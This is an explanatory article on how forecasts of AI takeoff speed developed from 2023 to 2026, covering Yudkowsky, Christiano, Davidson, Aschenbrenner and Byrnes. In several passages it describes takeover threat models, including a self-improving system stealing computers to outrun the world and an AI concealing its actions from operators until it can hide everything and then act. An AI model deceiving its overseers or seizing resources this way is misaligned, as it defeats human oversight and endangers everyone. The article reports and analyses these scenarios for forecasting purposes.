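# How expectations of AI takeoff changed after GPT-4 and reasoning models, 2023 to 2026

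## What do slow and fast takeoff mean, and what was expected before GPT-4?

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People disagree about how long it will last and what will drive it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, measure it from the first AI near human level to one that far exceeds people in almost every area, or alternatively to the point when machines do almost all economically productive work. They explain that a takeoff lasting years would let safety researchers study something close to the dangerous kind of system, allow concern to spread beyond specialists, and give rival developers time to catch up with the leader. If it lasted weeks, there would be little time to add to the safety work that existed when it began.

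A *slow takeoff* spreads over years, and AI has large, visible effects before the most powerful systems exist. A *fast takeoff* takes from days to about a year, with little warning from earlier systems. If AI went from matching people to far surpassing them in four years, that would count as a slow takeoff, even though it would be among the most abrupt changes in history.

Writers also define the terms differently. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years and "fast" for minutes to days, according to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of his chapter on speed. Cotton-Barratt and Ord draw their line between months and years. Bostrom would therefore have called both an eight-month and a three-year takeoff moderate, while they would call the first fast and the second slow.

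A smooth takeoff can also be fast, with AI progressing in small steps but the whole takeoff over in a year or two. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away.

### Speed and date

*Timelines* are forecasts of the date at which AI reaches some milestone. Short timelines do not imply a fast takeoff. Suppose one forecaster expects human-level AI in 2030 and thinks it will need another six years to go far beyond people. A second expects human-level AI in 2045 and thinks it will need only three more months to go that far. The second forecaster has longer timelines but expects a faster takeoff.

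If advanced AI arrives later, takeoff might even be faster. Suppose AI depends on an insight that theorists have yet to find, while computer chips keep getting cheaper. Every year of delay then adds to the computing power available to the first program that can use it properly. The same program would have run much more slowly if the insight had come decades earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, raised this worry in his blog post *Hard Takeoff* (2008). He thought hardware was already so far ahead of theory that getting AI right could produce a sudden jump.

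### The case for a sudden jump

The argument for a fast takeoff goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

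This loop, in which AI systems improve AI systems that then improve their successors, is now called *recursive self-improvement*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) points out that some writers apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost everything since the first tools, while others apply it only once AI has taken over the whole process. A claim that recursive self-improvement "has begun" therefore means little unless it specifies how much of the work AI is doing.

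The loop runs through AI research, which here means all research and development that improves AI systems, including engineering. Better AI supplies more research labour, because a program that can do a researcher's work can run in many copies and at high speed. That labour finds better algorithms, which make better AI. But ideas also get harder to find, because researchers pick the easy improvements first and each one after that takes more work than the last.

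If each round of improvement adds more research capacity than the next round needs to overcome its extra difficulty, progress speeds up by itself. If it adds less, progress slows, which can happen even when AI does all of the research. Good did not allow for this possibility when he wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues add that the explosion could also fail if research needs something that better AI does not supply, such as chips to run experiments on or human judgement about what to try. They also note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required an ever-growing research effort. This pattern weakens Good's case, although none of those industries made a product that could do the research itself.

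Bostrom based his argument on the same two forces. In his version, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort applied to improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. He expected effort to rise first when AI reached human level and attracted more interest and investment, and again after a "crossover", when most of the effort would come from the AI itself. Difficulty might also fall. Finding a single missing insight could make everything else work, a machine able to read could quickly absorb the internet, and its owners could buy it far more hardware. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but that a slow one couldn't be ruled out.

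The reading group's organiser found this weak. Reading most of the internet and buying extra hardware are one-off gains, and if they are cheap and useful, developers would probably have used them before the critical moment. The objection has aged well, since language models took in a large part of the internet's text long before anyone called them human-level. The argument then depends on the crossover, and the same summary uses a simple calculation to show how far off that can be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use. If its employees spend half a percent of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05 percent of its working time. The product does help the company improve it further, but only slightly.

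Yudkowsky thought the self-improvement loop would either run very fast or not take off at all. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he illustrates the stakes with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction's growth depended on how many new neutrons each neutron led to. At 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. Growth was this slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out with a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had reached 1.0006 on their own, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

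Counting improvements instead of neutrons gives three cases for AI. If each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size, self-improving AI fizzles. If it leads to slightly more than one, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy, and no single system matters much. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who expected the world economy to end up doubling every month to every year. The two debated in 2008, and Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the debate's standing among transhumanists to that of Lincoln against Douglas. If each improvement leads to well over one more, a single system rewrites its own software, rents or steals more computers, and goes far past everyone before the outside world can respond. Yudkowsky called this "hard takeoff" and "FOOM".

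Yudkowsky expected the third case partly because of evidence from biology. Evolution did not need exponentially more time to get from earlier hominids to modern humans, and fairly modest changes to an ape's brain produced a species that builds reactors. He also argued from feedback in general. *Hard Takeoff* holds that a process which feeds on its own output should either peter out or run away, and that it would proceed at a pace comfortable for people only if diminishing returns followed exactly the right law. One reader objected that Yudkowsky had just disclaimed any ability to calculate the trajectory, and asked how he could then rule out a moderate one. He answered that the speeds people can keep up with are a tiny part of a very large range. This answer has some force for a machine alone with its source code, but less for AI whose improvement depends for years on human staff and factories,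 since these hold it to human speeds at the start, as the same reader went on to say.

### The case for a gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued the opposing case in 2018, though he said many people in the field strongly disagreed with him. In his view, before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because worse versions are easier to make. That AI will have nearly as large an effect, so weaker systems will already have changed the world a great deal by the time the most powerful ones arrive. Likewise, before AI greatly speeds up AI research, less capable AI will speed it up a little. He thought evolution was weak evidence on the question because it never selected apes for science or engineering. AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so he expected usefulness to climb more evenly.

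Surprisingly, a slow takeoff therefore means more disruption at any given number of years before superintelligence. Yudkowsky called this framing misleading in 2021. The date of superintelligence is also in dispute, and people who believed in slow takeoff usually expected large effects to arrive later than believers in fast takeoff did.

He also attacked the main argument, saying that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology need not have even 10 percent of the impact. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, contained only a little that was new but still broke the trend in playing strength. The disagreement probably centres on whether usefulness rises along with the underlying technology or stays low until the technology crosses a threshold. Neither side could settle this by citing history, since each had its own examples.

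In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts tries to count past leaps in progress instead of trading examples. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human ability across most tasks.) It measures a leap by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, came in a single advance. Leaps of more than about ten years looked rare on measures anyone cared about, and the group had verified around five. It found none of the arguments that AI would be an exception convincing, though it left the question open. It responds to Good's loop by arguing that positive feedback is common but very seldom runs fast or far enough to dominate. However, the count only covers leaps, and a feedback loop need not contain one. AI Impacts concedes that each step could be only a little quicker than the last, and the result might still look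 like a jump to anyone living through it.

Christiano also offered a test. In the version AI Impacts records, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At about 3 percent growth a year, world output takes some 23 years to double, while doubling in four years requires about 19 percent. A slow takeoff would therefore include several years of growth at roughly that pace before growth reached 100 percent a year. Yudkowsky argued that this would not happen and expected output to stay near its usual trend until AI abruptly ended the world.

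*A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows that AI can develop gradually and still count as fast under this test. To use invented numbers, suppose AI accounts for 2 percent of world output and keeps growing tenfold every year, as it has for years, while everything else grows by 3 percent. Total output rises by about 21 percent in the first year and then multiplies by two and a half in the second. Over the four years before that second year begins, it grows by only about 35 percent, so no four-year doubling comes first. The test therefore classifies the takeoff as fast even though AI's growth rate never changed, because a small sector has little effect on total output until it is about to overtake the rest of the economy.

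### The systems and the yardsticks

Nearly all of these expectations were about machines that nobody had built yet. People could later check them against three successive waves of systems. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a large language model, a program that learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing and can then answer questions and write text and code. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, are language models that developers train further by reinforcement learning, rewarding success, so that they work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents are language models that can use a computer's files and tools to write a program, run it, read the errors and try again over many steps without a person directing each one.

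Arguments about these systems often use two measures of ability, which Cunningham and colleagues identify as the common ones and call flawed. The *time horizon*, from the research organisation METR, is the length of task that a model can complete with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score.

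Neither measures *uplift*, which is how many times more productive people are with AI than without it. An uplift figure means little without a statement of what it covers. If AI lets engineers write code twice as fast, the uplift on that labour is 2. But if writing code took half of a project's time and waiting for experiments took the other half, the project now takes three quarters as long, and the uplift on overall progress is about 1.3.

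## How did GPT-4 change expectations of takeoff in 2023 and 2024?

AI has changed too much since 2023 and 2024 for the numbers in those years' forecasts to serve as current estimates. The forecasts still matter because they tied the length of takeoff to measurable quantities, such as the computing power used to train a model.

Tom Davidson published a draft of *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* in January 2023, two months before GPT-4 came out. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He measures takeoff as the time from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably automate the tasks within a year if they made it a priority. The definition therefore measures what AI can do, and its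 effect on the economy may lag well behind.

### Davidson's model

The model starts with a guess at how much computation it would take, using 2020 algorithms, to train an AI that does every cognitive task as well as a professional. Davidson's middle guess was 10³⁶ arithmetic operations, which he adapted from an earlier Open Philanthropy model based on comparisons with human brains and evolution. The largest training run he counted had used about 3 × 10²⁴, leaving a gap of nearly twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Better algorithms narrow that gap by getting more out of each operation, so Davidson measured *effective compute*, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

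He then estimated that four orders of magnitude of the distance lie between the 20 percent AI and the 100 percent AI, though he thought anything from one to eight plausible. People with brains 10 percent larger score about five IQ points higher, and extrapolating a long way from that relationship suggests a gap of only one or two orders of magnitude. But GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that AI might need two more improvements of that size to cross the gap, which makes about five orders of magnitude. He considered all of this weak evidence.

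Effective compute in the largest training run grows when algorithms improve, chips get cheaper and companies spend more on them. Davidson expected investment to rise much faster once investors and governments "woke up" to AI's value, which he thought would happen when it could automate about 6 percent of tasks. Each year, developers could also roughly triple the share of the world's chips devoted to a single run, until that share reached a limit. In his simplest calculation, effective compute grew by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and 0.4 later, and crossing the gap took eight years. In a more careful version with extra bottlenecks, it took twelve.

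Both figures leave out AI's help with AI research. If AI can do half the tasks in a research project, the researchers can move to the other half and get twice as much of it done. AI keeps pace on its own half, so output doubles. AI can do more than keep pace because it runs in many copies, but as it does more, the human half increasingly limits output. Under Davidson's guess about the strength of that bottleneck, unlimited AI labour could raise output by at most another factor of four.

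Automating a share *x* of the tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − *x*) and the cube of that number. The multiplier is between 1.25 and about 2 at 20 percent automation, and between 4 and 64 at 75 percent, so most of the acceleration comes late. Adding this acceleration to the model cut takeoff from twelve years to five.

Davidson was unsure of nearly every input, so he ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from the ranges he found plausible. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years. Takeoff took less than ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than twelve years in another tenth. After using his judgement to adjust for factors the model leaves out, he still put the median at about three years.

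Davidson expected the next stage to be faster still, with less than a year between AI that matches professionals at everything and AI that far surpasses them. Training a model takes so much more computing power than running it that whoever trained the first AI to match professionals could run an enormous number of copies. In one of his examples, a tenth of the computers used for training would run 100 million AI researchers. Even if doubling the efficiency of AI software then took 4 million researcher-years, a hundred times more than in 2023, they would need only about a month. This assumes that the researchers can divide the work without long waits for experiments, and Davidson acknowledged that slow experiments and long training runs could slow progress.

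He forecast a takeoff of three or four years, counting from 20 percent automation, which is slow by the usual definition. Bostrom counted from human-level AI, and by that measure the same forecast is a fast takeoff.

The blogger Scott Alexander trusted Davidson's estimate of how long takeoff would last more than his estimate of when it would happen. Davidson's median year for full automation was 2043, close to what forecasters already believed. Alexander suspected that people who build models with dozens of adjustable inputs keep adjusting them until the answer seems reasonable. The length of takeoff had no accepted answer, so Davidson had less to adjust toward. When Alexander tried other inputs, he could easily change the date, but he had trouble finding plausible settings that removed the explosion.

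### What GPT-4 changed

The model's most important input was the computation needed for full automation. Davidson also ran it with a median requirement of about 10³¹ operations instead of 10³⁶, and gave his own probabilities for both cases, assuming that AGI arrives this century.

| | About 10³⁶ operations | About 10³¹ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Median year of full automation (model) | 2043 | 2033 |
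| Median length of takeoff (model) | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Takeoff under one year (Davidson's judgement) | 25% | 40% |
| Takeoff under three years (Davidson's judgement) | 50% | 70% |
| Takeoff under ten years (Davidson's judgement) | 80% | 90% |

If full automation requires less compute, it should arrive sooner. Takeoff should also be shorter, because the requirement for automating all tasks is closer to the minimum for automating 20 percent of them. Davidson thought 10²⁷ effective operations would be too few to automate 20 percent of tasks, so the gap between 20 and 100 percent is at most nine orders of magnitude if full automation takes 10³⁶, and at most four if it takes 10³¹. With the lower requirement, developers would also reach 20 percent while their largest training runs still used a small share of the world's chips, and could get much of the remaining compute by using more of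 them.

Full automation can also come sooner even though takeoff is slower. If the requirement stays fixed, a wider gap means that AI starts helping with research earlier, which brings full automation forward but makes takeoff last longer. When Davidson narrowed the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years, full automation was delayed by about three years.

GPT-4 made the lower computation requirement easier to believe. Epoch AI estimated that its training took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Even with a tenfold allowance for better algorithms since 2020, that is less than a billionth of 10³⁶. Yet GPT-4 could write working code and outscored most high-school students on university admission tests. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his midterms by 2029, after GPT-3.5 had scored no better than a D on one. GPT-4 got an A two months later.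 If GPT-4 could do this with the computation it used, it was hard to see why expert ability should need a billion times more.

The surge of interest in AI also made Davidson's assumptions about investment look dated. He had guessed that investors would wake up to AI's potential around 2034, which Alexander already thought was far too late by mid-2023. Alexander was also unsure whether AI could already do a fifth of all jobs. If it could, the three-year takeoff in Davidson's forecast had already started.

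Some readers had favoured a low requirement before GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, was using a requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ when Davidson's draft appeared. He also narrowed the gap to two orders of magnitude and assumed better returns to software research. With those inputs, the model projected that AI would automate 4 percent of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32 percent in 2026, and that the explosion would come in mid-2028.

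But the exam results could also point to a slower takeoff. AI may be far better suited to some tasks than to others, and answering exam questions is close to what a language model practises in training. Davidson saw such unevenness as a main reason the gap might be wide, since AI could automate the tasks that suit it long before the rest. GPT-4 was good evidence that the first tasks would be easy to automate, but much weaker evidence about how hard the last ones would be.

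### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling superhuman AI, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he called it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027.

He reached that date by counting orders of magnitude. He likened GPT-2, released in 2019, to a preschooler because it could just about string together a few sensible sentences, and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, training computation grew by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. Better algorithms added another 1 to 2, for a total of 4.5 to 6.

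Aschenbrenner also counted what he called "unhobbling", meaning changes that let people use abilities a model already has. Developers had trained models on human feedback so that they answered questions instead of continuing a text, got them to reason step by step, and given them tools. He couldn't convert these gains exactly into orders of magnitude, but he thought they were roughly as large as the others.

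Carrying these trends forward, Aschenbrenner expected about five more orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with three to six possible. Five was at the optimistic end of his estimates, because he thought two orders of magnitude of extra computing power very likely and three only plausible, and his best guess for algorithms was two. He thought another jump like the one from preschooler to high-school student would bring AI to expert level, and further unhobbling would turn the chatbot into a remote colleague able to work alone for weeks. Five orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4 is roughly 10³¹ operations with 2020 algorithms, so he was in effect assuming Davidson's lower requirement.

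He had once doubted such early dates because singling out one decade seemed arbitrary. He changed his mind when he spread his uncertainty over orders of magnitude instead of years. If nobody knows how many more AI needs, it is most likely to arrive while developers are adding them fastest. He expected more than ten in the 2020s, compared with 1 to 1.5 per decade from historical improvements in chips alone. He expected progress to slow after the early 2030s as spending approached its limits, so if AGI had not arrived by then, it might still be a long way off.

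He forecasts takeoff itself in the second chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024). He calculated that by 2027 there would be enough chips to run the equivalent of about 100 million human researchers. Algorithms had been improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, or five orders of magnitude a decade, and he thought the automated researchers could make a decade of that progress in a year or less. That would be as large a jump as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but starting from AI that already matched the best researchers.

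He also gave a slower version in which the last tenth of a researcher's job proves hard to automate. AI would then speed up the work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27, and multiply the pace of progress by at least three in 2027–28 and at least ten in 2028–29.

### The objections in 2024

Many of the objections concerned the date. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, rejected the comparison between language models and high-school students because students can drive and seldom invent court cases for a legal brief. He argued that language models match patterns and cannot reason, that good public training text might run out around 2028, and that nobody knew how to stop models from making things up. Part of his evidence was ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which people averaged 84 percent and the best AI system scored 43 percent. But in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model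 o3 scored 87.5 percent when allowed a great deal of computation.

Kannegieter's stronger objection was that Aschenbrenner's case for unhobbling consisted largely of things that "could" happen. Aschenbrenner conceded that progress might stall for lack of data, and he was confident that the laboratories would find a way round this mainly because they had succeeded before. He was also raising money for an investment fund based on his forecast. In *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'*, Leicht doubted that the market would give companies enough reason to push this far. Dubach later judged, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, that the forecasts that gave dates were more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

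AGI could come ten years later than Aschenbrenner expected and still be followed by a decade of progress in a year. Some critics doubted that progress would speed up that much. In *Thoughts on Leopold Aschenbrenner's "situational awareness"* (2024), the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote that he expected no intelligence explosion this decade and perhaps none ever.

Aschenbrenner thought the best counterargument came from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics already worked on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the leading laboratories produced most of the progress on the most advanced models. Bradbury's explanation was that the academics lacked computing power for experiments. Millions of automated researchers would face the same shortage, since they would have no more chips for experiments than the human researchers had.

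Aschenbrenner replied that most academics worked on other problems and didn't know the laboratories' methods. He also expected automated researchers to waste far less computing power, because they would avoid bugs and predict many results without running experiments. Colleagues had told him that getting things right the first time could cut the computing needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten, and he thought AI could achieve at least a tenfold gain overall. His forecast depends heavily on that number, because with a threefold gain, a decade of progress would take more than three years.

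He had a separate answer to the worry that ideas get harder to find. Algorithms had become about 100 times more efficient in four years, while the research staff of a leading laboratory had grown perhaps tenfold, so each round of progress seemed to make possible more research than the next round needed. This comparison assumes that all of the improvement came from the staff, although they also had far more computing power for experiments by the end of those years.

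*Situational Awareness Summarized—Part 2* raises the question of why Aschenbrenner expected 100 million fast researchers who were improving their own minds to fit only a decade of progress into a year, rather than a century or a millennium. He started from a roughly millionfold increase in research effort and judged, without a model to calculate the figure, that at least a tenfold speed-up would remain after all the bottlenecks.

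## How did those who expected a fast takeoff explain gradual progress in language models?

Language models improved in visible steps, and companies earned money from them long before they could match people at everything. Paul Christiano had expected roughly this. In 2021 he predicted that poor coding assistants would come first, then slightly better ones, and that they would greatly speed up programming before the most powerful AI arrived. People who expected a fast takeoff had to explain why this gradual progress didn't count against their view.

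### Yudkowsky's claim about the late stage

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave his explanation before GPT-4 existed, so he didn't devise it in response to that model. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated takeoff in an online chat in September 2021, and MIRI (2021), Yudkowsky's research institute, published the transcript two months later. Yudkowsky compared AI to something climbing out of the atmosphere. He said his more confident claims were about what happens once it is above the turbulence, and that almost anything could happen before then. He didn't think he could claim to be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply within two and programmers everywhere started using it.

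He also had a reason to expect little economic disruption before an AI takeover. He argued that regulation slows much of the economy. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and regulators took up the rest of the time, so designing one in an hour would change little. An AI that could build houses would have to follow the same building rules as people, unless it was able to take over the world and could ignore them.

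A small gain in ability might also cause a large change in behaviour. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing would hold back in case its operators noticed, then act once it could hide everything.

Christiano answered that if some AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, an AI built years earlier could have done it in a month and would have taken off first. He pictured AI doubling the speed of the whole research field, then perhaps doubling it again after six months and again after another three. AI would overtake human researchers when it contributed about as much as they did, and he guessed it would then take about a year to become twice as useful. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure AI progress well enough to tell when that point had come.

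They also disagreed about where the dangerous system would come from. Christiano expected so much money and competition in AI that nobody would find a huge improvement the others had missed. Yudkowsky thought big inventions often came from the edge of a field, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane had. He thought somebody might spend a billion dollars on the right approach before anyone else had spent a hundred million. In that case, language models could improve visibly and steadily while the takeoff began somewhere else.

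### Smooth curves and abrupt effects

Even if takeoff does come from language models, it could be hard to spot on a smooth curve. Astral Codex Ten illustrates Yudkowsky's point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper about a benchmark, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society, although the rate of improvement hasn't changed. Brains may have evolved this way. The step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to people each multiplied the number of neurons by about four, but only the second produced a species that took over the world.

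Christiano replied that evolution never selected apes for science. The blog illustrates this with a hypothetical company that has brilliant products but no sales department. Sales jump when the company opens one, but only because it had neglected something obvious for years. AI companies, by contrast, are unlikely to overlook an easy change that would make their products ten times better.

The IQ example explains smooth benchmark scores better than it explains revenue. The AI in the example is worth almost nothing until it suddenly transforms everything, but customers were already paying for language models that were much worse than people at many tasks. If sales rise for years, the models must be getting more useful, and Christiano said usefulness would grow gradually. The next step could still have a far larger effect than the earlier ones, but someone who expects a fast takeoff then needs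 a reason to think there is a threshold ahead.

### Byrnes's brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, accepts that language models have improved gradually but doesn't think a takeoff will come from them. A physicist who now works on AI safety, he expects superintelligence to come from a different, more brain-like design that nobody has found yet.

Byrnes points to the human brain as evidence that such a design is possible. The plan for it has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet it was enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets. He argues that language models get almost all of their power from imitating human writing. This makes them useful early, but it is unclear how to take them far beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. It would attract little attention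 until it could do something language models couldn't, and he thinks most of the work on it would be done by then.

Byrnes guesses that getting from that point to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, over no more than about two years. *AI 2027* estimates that the same step would take millions of person-years. Byrnes also thinks that something like a single gaming graphics card could be enough to train a human-level AI of this kind.

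The takeoff Byrnes expects doesn't depend on AI improving AI. In Bostrom's terms of effort and difficulty, people who expect a fast takeoff from language models usually think the difficulty of improving AI is high and rising, but that automated researchers will make effort rise faster. Byrnes thinks the difficulty will be low once someone has the right design. He expects the new AI to become good at AI research only after it is good at nearly everything else, and he thinks Yudkowsky put too much weight on that last stage.

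If such a valuable design exists, we might expect someone to have found it already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, though he offers wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He argues that the new design could only lead to a gradual takeoff if some bottleneck let the AI become impressive but kept it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't see what that bottleneck would be. His inability to identify one is weak evidence that none exists, since nobody has built the machine yet. His main premise is that language models will never reach superintelligence, but in the essay he only states this belief and doesn't defend it.

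Coding agents gave some reason to doubt that premise. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, recorded in early 2026 for the podcast Doom Debates, Byrnes said he had never had a firm view of how far language models would go, but if forced to guess, he would probably have guessed too low. He withdrew his earlier prediction that they would "plateau", because they could keep improving in some ways and still never equal the brain in others.

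Byrnes thinks language models lack the ability to keep building new ideas on other new ideas for years. A model can work with a new idea that is in its current text, but most of its knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that developers adjust during training. Byrnes doubts that language models can keep adding good new knowledge to their weights indefinitely. He said that if millions of them spent thousands of years in a sealed box, they wouldn't invent science and technology as people did.

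Nobody can run that experiment, but Byrnes also suggested a smaller one. He guessed that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, he would be better at using it than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The interviewer, who shares much of Byrnes's pessimism, thought that novelty was becoming a poor dividing line. Once an AI has done something, people can always decide in hindsight that it wasn't really novel. This is a problem for Byrnes unless he and his critics agree beforehand on what would count as novel.

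### How much should gradual progress change anyone's mind?

Christiano raised the same problem in 2021. Yudkowsky repeatedly said that AlphaGo and GPT-3 had surprised believers in gradual progress. The two had trouble finding anything that Yudkowsky's view ruled out in the next few years, and Christiano said that a view that makes no distinct predictions shouldn't get credit when events favor it. He guessed that the value of Codex would quickly reach less than $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he might be willing to bet on "literally anything else". Christiano thought that someone who believed almost anything could happen should be a little surprised each time the boring thing happened.

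How much gradual progress should surprise people who expected a fast takeoff depends on how likely it was under their view. Suppose someone starts out thinking that fast and gradual takeoffs are equally likely. AI then improves steadily for years and earns a lot of money before it can do AI research alone, an outcome that had a 90 percent chance under the gradual view. The table uses invented numbers to show how that person's estimate would change under three readings of the fast view.

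| What the fast view implied about the early years | Chance it gave to steady progress | Chance of a fast takeoff afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the gradual view | 90% | 50% |
| Steady progress would be a mild surprise | 60% | 40% |
| AI would matter little until very late | 30% | 25% |

The middle row fits Yudkowsky best, judging by the 2021 transcript. Christiano asked whether it would be surprising if AI were "a pretty big deal" in ten years without any "crazy AGI", and Yudkowsky said it would be, but only mildly. He could imagine far better coding tools and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI companions by then. Steady progress should therefore lower confidence in his view only modestly. It should lower confidence more in the view that AI would remain a curiosity until the last moment. Repeating the calculation for every new model would overstate the evidence, because a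 trend that has been steady for four years is likely to stay steady for a fifth on either view.

Byrnes's argument splits the fast-takeoff view into two versions, one in which takeoff comes from language models and one in which it comes from an unknown design. Suppose each started at 25 percent, making up the original 50 percent, and steady progress had a 30 percent chance under the first and a 90 percent chance under the second. After years of steady progress, the first falls to 10 percent and the second rises to 30 percent. The total is still 40 percent, but most of it now depends on a system that nobody has built.

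Some outcomes would be much stronger evidence. Christiano expected investment in AI research to reach trillions of dollars, probably with revenue to match, and Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Suppose the fast view gave this outcome a 10 percent chance and the gradual view gave it 70 percent. Someone who thought the two views equally likely would then lower the chance of a fast takeoff to one in eight after seeing it happen. But later that night Yudkowsky added that the world might spend a trillion dollars on what looked like AI research and still be destroyed by an odd prototype developed separately. That exception makes the test much weaker. He did accept that if AI clearly caused world output to grow by 10 percent in a year, it would look like the start of Christiano's scenario. Yudkowsky's own forecast was harder to bet on, because he could win only when the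 world was about to end.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one disagreement that would be settled by 2025, about whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, written in early 2022, Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4 percent chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold-medal ability by the end of 2025 at 16 percent or more.

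Yudkowsky and Christiano bet "epistemic credit", meaning how much weight other people should give to each man's views. Yudkowsky had given gold a 16 percent chance and Christiano had given it 8, so a gold would double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's, which is one bit of credit. If there was no gold, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit, because his 92 percent chance of that outcome was only slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84. Christiano later added that people could reasonably change their weights by less, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought about the question very carefully.

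Yudkowsky won his bet with Christiano about the International Math Olympiad. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* reports that Google's AlphaProof solved four of the six problems in 2024. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that a language model had solved five, just enough for gold. An OpenAI researcher quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* said the company had tested its model under the contestants' rules, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. A comment under Christiano's post says that the prediction market on the bet resolved to yes and that Christiano confirmed it.

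Christiano had said beforehand that losing the bet might raise his chance of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, and his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 percent. He had also said he would change these estimates less if the winning AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. In *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), Epoch AI judged that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved.

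AI's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad was better evidence about when powerful AI would arrive than about how fast takeoff would be. Christiano expected smooth progress mainly in crowded and valuable fields, and in 2022 he noted that few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so a jump there wouldn't contradict his view. AI had also solved four problems the year before, so it had already made substantial progress before reaching gold. Yudkowsky came closer on the date, though the only probability he had committed to was far below 50%.

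## Did reasoning models point to a faster or a slower takeoff?

Reasoning models, including the language models that won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, gave developers a new way to improve AI just as an older one seemed to be running out. This suggested a faster takeoff. But their best answers took far more computation than an ordinary chatbot's, so fewer copies could run at once, which suggested a slower takeoff.

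### How reasoning models work

Developers make a reasoning model by further training a language model that has finished pretraining, its initial training on text. They give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known answer or a coding task with tests. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. When the answer is right, the training program adjusts the model to make similar reasoning more likely.

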